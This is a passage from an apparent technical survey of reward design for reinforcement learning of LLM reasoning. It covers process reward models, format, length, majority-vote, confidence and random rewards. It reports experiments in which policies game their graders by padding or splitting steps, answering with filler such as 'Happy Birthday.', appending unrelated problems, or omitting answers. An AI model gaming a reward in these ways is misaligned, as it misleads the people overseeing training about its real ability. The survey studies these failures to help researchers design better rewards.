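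Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

r′ = min(r − η, 0)

A good step now earns nothing and a bad one loses points. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for a right answer already covers it. Adding up the rewards from step k onwards cancels everything except rₖ, so the credit for a step no longer depends on how many steps follow it.

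For example, take a solution with scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.92, then add ten filler steps that each score 0.90:

| Solution | Sum | Clip, η = 0.9 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3.47 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| With ten filler steps | 12.47 | −0.20 | 0.95 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

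| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness alone | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With summed step scores, after one of five epochs | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Rewarding the model with the sum of its step scores left it well below its starting point after one pass through the data. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse, but using both scored only about one point higher than rewarding correctness alone. Stronger models improved less. The greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the best model trained, went from 83.30% to 83.38%.

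When DeepSeek described R1 in 2025, it listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. R1 did very well with rewards for correctness and format, so scoring individual steps looked unnecessary as well as risky.

Cheng and colleagues argued that summing the scores was the main problem. In one of their training examples, the PRM gave high scores to three planning steps and mostly low scores to the six solving steps. Scores here could be negative. The table shows the credit each step gets when its score is added to all later scores, with no baseline subtracted. The last column shows the credit under their alternative, which takes the minimum instead of the sum.

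| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

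The sum reinforces all the planning and discourages all the solving, including step 4, which the grader scored as correct. Repeated updates like this produced a model that planned without solving. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never substituted any numbers.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a correctness reward on a tenth of the questions didn't prevent the collapse.

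### Averaging the scores

Averaging the step scores instead of summing them caps the reward, however long the solution gets. *rePIRL* (2026) averages step rewards for this reason, although it does so when training the reward model. The policy can still raise the average by adding easy steps to a flawed solution.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the exact condition. If a solution has k steps and the policy adds m more, the average changes by

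m/(k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

In the example above, the ten original steps average 0.80 and the 20 added steps average 1, so adding them raises the average by 20/30 × 0.20, or about 0.13. Padding raises the reward whenever the added steps score higher than the original steps' average. It therefore raises the reward most for flawed solutions and not at all for a solution whose steps all score 1. If the grader scores restatements below the solution's average, padding lowers the reward.

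Grader models often give a solution a higher score when it contains redundant steps. Shihab and colleagues added such steps to 4,687 solutions without changing the answers. One widely used grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, raised its score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. This is a relative increase, so a solution that started near zero could pass the 10% threshold with a very small change.

Rahman and colleagues showed what happens when a policy trains on such an average. Their grader was a 14B generative PRM that writes a check of each step, calls the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. One of the rewards they tried was

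r = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, began to split its work into smaller steps, and the average step count rose along with the reward. On a problem about number bases, it took 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. The first three steps of the longer one state only that there is a problem and that the notation stands for numbers. The longer solution also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and then discards it, a mistake that isn't in the shorter one.

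Splitting a solution into more steps directly raises the reward only slightly. If the grader marked one step wrong in both the original and the split version, the reward would rise from 0.979 to 0.990. But when the grader accepts every answer in a group, the rewards differ only in their step averages, and GRPO scales these small differences up to full strength, as it does with a small length bonus. The same thing happens when the grader rejects every answer, and those solutions have more errors for splitting to dilute. This reward was the worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

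The weight on the share of correct steps matters more in groups with both right and wrong answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also rewards this share, with a weight of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and puts the remaining weight on the final answer. At 0.9, a wrong answer with 28 of 30 steps right would get 0.84, more than the 0.82 for a right answer with 8 of 10 steps right. At 0.5, the wrong answer would get 0.47 and the right one 0.90.

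### Dividing each score by the number of steps

Another reward in Rahman and colleagues' comparison, taken from an earlier method called TANGO, had the opposite effect. Each step in a solution of K steps gets +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it isn't. The method standardises these rewards over all the steps of all the solutions to a question, then credits each step with the sum of the standardised rewards from that step to the end of the solution.

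Suppose two solutions contain the same correct reasoning, but one presents it as a single step and the other as nine:

| Solution | Reward per step | Standardised | Credit for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Nine steps | 0.11 | −0.33 | −3.00 |

Both solutions earn a total of 1 before standardising. But the average over all ten steps is 0.2, and every step of the longer solution falls below it. Training therefore discourages a completely correct solution because it has more steps. The step credit had a weight of 0.2 and the verdict had a weight of 0.8, but the verdict contributes nothing if the grader accepts every answer.

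The policy eventually put whole solutions inside a single pair of step tags. The grader still tried to split the text into steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the policy kept receiving positive advantages.

Cheng and colleagues got the same result in a different way. They subtracted a baseline, the average step reward in the other responses, from each step's reward. If the baseline is 0.1 and two responses each earn 0.5 in total, a response with ten steps ends up with 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, while a response with one step gets 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Their code started a new step at every blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, the policy solved a geometry problem at length, using coordinates and the distance formula, and the grader counted the whole solution as one step.

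They fixed this by computing the baseline from tokens and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual length. Dr. GRPO made a similar correction to remove a bias caused by dividing by response length. In both cases, the original adjustment looked neutral but rewarded the policy for changing the format of its answers.

### Taking the lowest score

People who use PRMs to select answers commonly rank each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training with a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

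G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and G = 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get no credit. In the nine-step example, the planning steps get −0.70 instead of a large reward. The credit also stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the policy writes.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

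rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and as T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step. Ordinary code can then add up the transformed scores. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which would give the first step in the example a transformed score of −0.66.

This worked much better than the sum. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as training on correctness alone in about 30% as many steps.

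When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, adding a step can never raise the reward. If a grader wrongly gives low scores to 5% of correct steps, a correct ten-step solution will avoid a low score about 60% of the time, while a correct one-step solution will avoid one 95% of the time. The safest way to get a high reward is therefore to write one short, obviously correct statement.

At step 270, the share of right answers dropped sharply while the grader's reward went up. The policy was writing "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the grader's scores as the reward. They attribute it to the grader scoring each step from the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows.

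The grader scored slightly higher than the previous best open PRM in the paper's comparison, with an F1 score of 57.5 against 56.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. ProcessBench uses solutions from models that were trying to solve the problem, so it doesn't include irrelevant outputs like "Happy Birthday."

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw an even faster collapse with a different grader. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only PRM scores as the reward. When the grader was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the reward was the minimum step score, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

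### Using only the last step's score

Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Skywork grader that estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. For this grader, they used the last step's score as the reward, so scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give a reward of 0.9. The number of steps doesn't directly affect the reward, so splitting or merging steps doesn't increase it by itself.

The reward still rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning instead of collapsing to one sentence. The gap here clearly came from errors in the grader's scores, since an accurate estimate of the chance of success would have stayed near zero.

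To find out what the grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy answer AIME 2025 problems. They rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The paper attributes this part to style. Rephrasing doesn't usually lower scores this much. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores of a larger Skywork grader by only 0.02 on average. Training had probably adapted the wording of the policy's solutions to the grader.

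The other 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, isn't necessarily better reasoning. Rephrasing leaves the layout and the choice of steps intact, and the policy may have adapted those to the grader too. But a small model's reasoning could improve somewhat without producing more right answers on problems as hard as these. Scoring the steps with a different grader, or having people read them, would help distinguish better reasoning from adaptation to the grader.

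The experiment also made reward hacking unusually likely. The policy was small and trained on problems from a single competition, nearly all of which were too hard for it. It could hardly earn reward by solving them, so the main way to raise its reward was to write steps that the grader scored highly. A policy that can solve half its training questions can earn reward by solving them instead. The result is most relevant to whether step scores will help on questions the model never gets right.

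### Adding correct answers back in

Collapse into a greeting or an empty sentence is easy to prevent if some of the reward depends on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues gave their policies about 8,000 problems. One version used PRM scores throughout, and also rewarded right answers on a random tenth of the problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Starting model | Untrained | Correctness alone | PRM alone | PRM with 10% correctness |
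|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

(For the PRM-only version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues print an average of 49.3%, but their five scores average 48.3%.)

The mixed reward did best on all three models. Its best result, 53.3%, is 5 points above rewarding correctness alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the model got nine more of the 40 questions right. Without AMC, the lead is 0.6 points. The other two models are better evidence because their leads of 2.7 and 3.8 points depend much less on AMC or not at all.

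Two details make the PRM look better than it would to a developer starting from scratch. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so the PRM-only results leave out the later collapse. The mixed version needed only about 800 known answers, but its grader was trained on PRM800K's human labels.

A correctness reward doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in the mixed version on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The first long, repetitive responses with right answers had appeared four steps earlier, and the answer checker gave them full reward. Scoring repetitive responses as wrong helped little, because the model began repeating itself in different words, which the repetition measure couldn't detect.

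Rahman and colleagues also tried leaving step scores out of the reward. Their simplest reward uses only the grader's final verdict on the answer. The grader has no answer key and still checks every step before reaching that verdict.

Without rules about format, the policy attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds, where the right answer was 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The grader gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on the benchmarks fell to almost zero.

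They then gave zero to any response that didn't have exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With those rules, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning only) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| Verdict of a PRM that only labels steps | 44.1% |
| Verdict of a PRM that writes out its checks | 47.4% |

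Surprisingly, a grader without an answer key did better than the answer key. Its lead was still nearly 4 points when averaged over 16 attempts per question, so it wasn't just luck on single attempts. Judging each step wasn't enough to produce the lead, since the PRM that only labels steps did no better than the answer key. The lead appeared when the grader also wrote out its checks.

One possible explanation is that the grader rejects right answers that rest on bad reasoning, so luck earns less. Another is that the grader is a 14B model that learned from a 32B model's judgements, and passed some of that knowledge on to the 7B policy. The experiment doesn't separate these. (Rahman and colleagues also tested rewards for agreement and confidence, which the next section covers.)

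The step-based reward Selective Advantage starts from the verdict and removes the update on steps that don't fit it, such as a correct step in a failed solution. It averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks during training, the highest of the four rewards, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But it needed a penalty related to the number of steps, because without one, solutions kept getting longer until the grader could no longer find most of their errors.

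### Limiting step scores to right answers

Other designs use step scores only after checking the final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that adds a reward for good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. Liu and colleagues describe two more methods, PAPO and PROF. PAPO compares the quality of reasoning only among right answers. PROF uses step scores to choose training examples instead of adding them to the reward. It keeps right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones.

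With the first two designs, padding can't increase the reward for a wrong answer, and an empty response gets no reward. Padding can still help when every answer in a group is right, because then only the step scores differ. If the developer averages those scores, training rewards the policy for splitting its steps, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Conditional Reward Modeling, the step grader from the previous section, changes the scores themselves instead of limiting when they count.

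Researchers disagree about whether step scores are worth using when an answer key exists. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that learning from outcomes can be as efficient as learning from steps if the training data covers enough of the possible solutions. They also report that in PAPO's experiments, training on PRM scores alone led to collapse, and multiplying the scores by the correctness reward gave only small, inconsistent gains. They leave open whether PRMs are limited in principle or have just been used badly.

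The experiments in this section suggest that much of the trouble with step scores comes from how they are used. Cheng and colleagues used the same PRM in both of their versions. Training collapsed immediately when they summed the step scores, but matched training on correctness alone when they used the minimum. However, the policies in all of these training runs had 7 billion parameters or fewer and worked on mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Step scores would be more valuable for tasks where a program can't do this, such as long proofs in ordinary language. But PURE's stable runs depended on adding a correctness reward, which developers wouldn't have for those tasks.

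## Training on correlates without an answer key

Most of the rewards described so far included a term for correctness, which limited the harm that training on a correlate could do. Many tasks, such as writing a legal argument, have no answer that a program can check, and even in mathematics someone has to write the answer key. Some developers therefore train on a correlate alone.

Nearly all the experiments below use mathematics questions with known answers, but they use the answers only to measure accuracy, not to compute the reward. A developer without answers would see the reward rise but could not measure accuracy.

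### Format and length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, replaced correctness with two features that a simple program can measure. The format reward F is 1 if the response puts a valid mathematical expression in its answer box, and 0 otherwise. The length reward G depends on x, the response's length as a share of the maximum, and peaks at a chosen point p:

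G = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

G = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

A response with a valid box earns F + G. Any other response earns G if G is negative, and otherwise 0. With p at its default of 0.5, the rewards are:

| Share of maximum length | Valid box | No valid box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −1 |

Nothing here depends on the question. Filler of the right length that ends with a boxed 7 would earn the maximum. Even so, average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 came close to that of a correctness reward:

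| Starting model | Untrained | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The 7B model's lead over correctness isn't convincing, because more than half of it comes from two extra AIME questions. Xin and colleagues also tried a length reward made of two straight lines, with the same peak and endpoints as the original. It scored 51.0%, slightly below format alone. They conclude that the exact shape doesn't matter much, but the two nearly identical rewards gave results almost 6 points apart, so much of the length term's apparent benefit on this model could be noise.

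The method worked mainly because the starting model could already solve most of the questions. Before training, the 7B model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once in 64 attempts, and no version of the training raised that above 94.4%. On a single attempt it solved only 50.8%. Training therefore had to make the model more reliable, which a format reward can partly do. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that about 20% of this model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. A response that loops until it runs out of room never gives an answer, so rewarding a valid box discourages looping. About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps, when the model was mostly learning the format.

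The shape of the length term also matters at extreme values of p. With p at 1, the reward always favored longer responses, which soon approached the length limit and were cut off. With p at 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy fell after an early rise. Values from 0.4 to 0.8 gave accuracies between 55.4% and 57.4%. For comparison, Xin and colleagues ran the STILL-3 length reward, which includes correctness but keeps rising up to the limit, and 52.9% of responses were cut off by step 54.

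To check for padding, the researchers measured the longest repeated passage in each response as a share of the response's length. This share was high at first, mainly because the model wrote many answer boxes in a row. It dropped within 15 training steps and stayed low, but an average can hide individual failures. In one published response, about two dog walkers, the model gets x = 0, which the question rules out, and then repeatedly solves the same equation "step by step again".

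The training curves cover only about 100 steps. Once every response to a question has a valid box, only length still affects the responses' relative rewards, and GRPO scales up even small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Longer training might therefore have hurt performance.

### Agreement among samples

A majority-vote reward uses the model's own most common answer as the answer key. The developer samples several responses to a question, counts the final answers, and gives a reward of 1 to each response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

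Agreement among a model's answers is initially a reasonable correlate of correctness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 question from Qwen2.5-3B. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of intermediate frequency varied sharply in reliability.

In their ScalePRM experiments, Rahman and colleagues rewarded a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the most common of 16 answers. At first, its accuracy kept up with that of a run rewarded only for correctness. After 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

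A single question shows part of the mechanism. Suppose the model answers it correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. The vote goes to the wrong answer, so GRPO discourages the right one:

| True accuracy | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | −1.22 | +0.82 |
| 20% | 0.80 | −2.00 | +0.50 |
| 5% | 0.95 | −4.36 | +0.23 |
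| 0% | 1.00 | none left | 0 |

As accuracy falls, the reward rises, and each remaining right answer is discouraged more strongly. At 0% accuracy every response agrees, so the updates stop and accuracy cannot recover. With 16 samples at 40% accuracy, the right answer wins the vote outright by luck about 14% of the time and ties another 14%, but this rarely reverses the trend.

If the wrong 60% had been spread over many different answers, the right answer would have won the vote and accuracy would have risen towards 100%. In this simple picture, training moves accuracy towards mode accuracy (how often the most common answer is right). Mode accuracy is usually higher than ordinary accuracy, which would explain the early improvement.

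The collapse probably happened because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If a model answers 0 to everything, its answers always agree, so training can raise the reward by making answers more uniform across questions, including those the model used to get right. Wrong majority answers don't explain the collapse, because questions with a right majority should have stayed right.

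Fixing the labels before training removes that incentive. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) labeled each problem with the most common answer among 64 responses from the model before training, and never updated the labels. A model that always answered 0 would match few of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.1 points on MATH-500 after 300 steps of training on these labels, compared with 29.1 points when trained on the correct answers.

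Fixed labels can contain many errors and still be useful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels, and Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. This suggests that the main danger is labels that change as the policy changes, and that wrong labels alone didn't cause the ScalePRM collapse.

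### Confidence

Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from a blind guess. At each position in a response, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over the response. For T positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

S = −(1/TV) × sum of log(V × p)

where p is the probability of one token at one position, and the sum runs over all tokens and positions. With a vocabulary of two words, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction scores 1.61. The score keeps rising as the model becomes more certain, whether or not the favoured word is right.

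*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward, and reported that it matched GRPO trained with true answers on mathematics. The paper argues that recomputing self-certainty with the current model guards against exploitation.

The ScalePRM paper reports a much worse result with Intuitor. Reward rose throughout, but after 150 steps the model's pass@16, the share of questions it solves at least once in 16 attempts, collapsed. The model was confidently giving wrong answers. This is worse than a drop in single-attempt accuracy because the model had mostly stopped producing right answers, so sampling more wouldn't recover them. In the weak-supervision study, training on self-certainty led to collapse with every model and subject. Shorter training could explain Intuitor's better result, but these experiments don't settle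 that.

### Code-like reasoning

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python while solving a mathematics question, then writes down what it thinks the program would output. It has no way to run the code. Shao and colleagues found this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. The 1.5B version showed the same pattern, but in two other models the relation was reversed:

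| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

These figures pool different questions, so code might be more common on easier ones. To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, consistent with the correlations.

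They also rewarded the feature directly, giving 1 to any response that contained the string "python" and 0 to the rest. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in over 99% of its answers. Accuracy in the Qwen2.5-Math models rose by at least as much as with the prompt, while other models improved little. This is a rare case where training on a correlate with no correctness term clearly helped, because writing code made these models more accurate and because the reward produces no further updates once every answer contains the word.

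Rewarding "python" also limits improvement in a way that rewarding correctness doesn't, because it would block the model from moving away from code. When the model was trained on true answers, its code use rose at first and then declined as it got better at reasoning in words. After 150 steps, accuracy was 78.2% and 237 of the 500 answers used code, down from 325 before training.

### Gains from random rewards

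In one run, Shao and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

The proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is the clipping in GRPO, which typically stops reinforcing a token once an update has raised its probability by 20% in relative terms. A token that starts at 90% can't rise that far, so the limit never applies to it, but a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off some of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to write. This model already tended to write code, and the share of its answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement in 650 steps, though some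 runs improved by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO moved towards the action the starting policy preferred, while a standard policy gradient did not.

Other researchers dispute that clipping is the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations:

- **Memorised questions:** given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
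- **Model strength:** the clipping bias may be too small to carry a signal, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) complicates any explanation based on code. It found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, though the model almost never used code on either, before or after training.

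ScalePRM tested the same coin-flip reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy stayed flat at 29.67%, averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The model was first fine-tuned on 113,000 structured solutions and already scored 79.0% on MATH-500 before the random rewards, while Shao and colleagues' model reached only about 71% after them. The fine-tuning had probably already fixed whatever the random rewards fix. The number of updates each run made per batch may also matter, since clipping has no effect when there is only one.

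A random-reward run is therefore a useful control for any new correlate. If random rewards improve performance nearly as much as the correlate does, the correlate's content isn't responsible for much of the gain. But both runs have to start from the same checkpoint, because random rewards might improve a base model even if they don't improve a fine-tuned one.

### How low baselines inflate the gains

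Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They argue that most of them understated how well the models did before training. *Spurious Rewards* puts Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, while other evaluations put it at about 64%. The choice makes a large difference to the gains:

| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
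|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote, fixed labels | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* objected in the comments that a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores as much as the baselines'. The critics agreed that someone should re-evaluate all the models the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained models weren't available.

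In at least one case, a poor evaluation setting made a format reward look as effective as a correctness reward. With greedy decoding, Xin and colleagues' untrained 7B model scored 50.8% on MATH-500, and the versions trained on the MATH dataset scored 72.8% with the format reward and 73.0% with the correctness reward. In a separate comparison at a sampling temperature of 0.6, the untrained model scored 61.7%, the format version 70.1% and the correctness version 74.0%. The untrained model's score was 11 points higher in the second comparison, while the trained versions' scores changed by less than 3 points. As a result, the gain from the format reward shrank from 22 points to 8, and the correctness version's lead over the format version grew from 0.2 points to about 4.

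Shao and colleagues have since become more cautious. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, they write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that don't reflect a real improvement in capability.

### When these signals last

The weak-supervision study compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With a majority-vote reward, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains, which were in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after roughly 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

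Rahman, Shen and colleagues link this to how quickly a model exhausts its training reward. They trained on just eight questions with true answers, and recorded the step at which the reward first came within 1% of its maximum:

| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | MATH-500 gain by then | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +0.9 |
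| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | −1.9 |

The Llama model learned the eight answers fastest and gained least elsewhere, which suggests that it was memorising them. But learning speed doesn't precisely predict gains elsewhere, since the second model levelled off much sooner than the first and gained slightly more on this benchmark.

The Llama model still gave varied responses, and they were more diverse than Qwen's. The relevant difference was in what the researchers call faithfulness, the share of responses whose reasoning supports the final answer. Many of Llama's right answers on mathematics followed reasoning that didn't justify them. A language model made these judgements, with only a small check by people.

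They then tried to fix the weakness before reinforcement learning by training the base version of Llama3.2-3B further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on 43,500 questions with full reasoning traces. The resulting model improved when rewarded by majority vote, when trained on only eight questions, and when 70% of labels were wrong. Majority voting no longer produced substantial gains when the fine-tuning used the same questions with only final solutions. Fine-tuning on traces without the extra mathematical text gave modest gains.

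Rahman, Shen and colleagues attribute the recovery to more faithful reasoning, and faithfulness did increase. But training on the traces also gave the model new methods and made its responses much longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. The traces came only from solutions with correct final answers, so the preparation that made majority voting work relied on an answer key. A developer without one would need another source of reliable examples.

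## Detecting when the reward and accuracy have separated

When a model trains on a correlate, the reward usually rises whether accuracy is improving or collapsing. Other measurements are needed to tell which is happening, and some of the obvious ones are misleading. The legal-reasoning study *Better Call Reward* is useful here because it logged correctness throughout training without rewarding it.

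### A run that rewarded legal style

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored the answer and scored three surface features:

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each feature is a count, standardised against 24 responses from the untrained model and clipped to between −3 and 3. Those responses averaged 108 words, and the length score rose until about 308 words. But generation stopped at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of this kind of text, so the model could always raise its length score by writing more, up to the limit.

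Over 476 training steps, the smoothed reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of the run. On 320 held-out questions, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 0.556 | 0.657 |
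| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

After training, the model answered 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, so its overall accuracy was 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072. If it had still answered 90% of the questions at that accuracy, its overall accuracy would have been 0.591, so missing answers account for the whole fall.

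The rise from 55.6% to 65.7% is weak evidence that the model kept its legal judgement. The 65.7% is based on about 35 answers and has a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, and the 20.0% represents one right answer out of five.

The researchers give two explanations for the missing answers but could not distinguish between them. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, which the paper's subtitle calls "strategic abstention". Or it may have used up its 256-token limit on prose before reaching the answer line.

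The second explanation, truncation, seems more likely. The paper's formal argument for abstention establishes only that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward, and an equally long response with an answer would score just as well. Response lengths also clustered at the limit. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle the question. An easier first check would be to count the unanswered responses that ended before the limit, since truncation can't explain those.

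### A measure of correctness that missed the collapse

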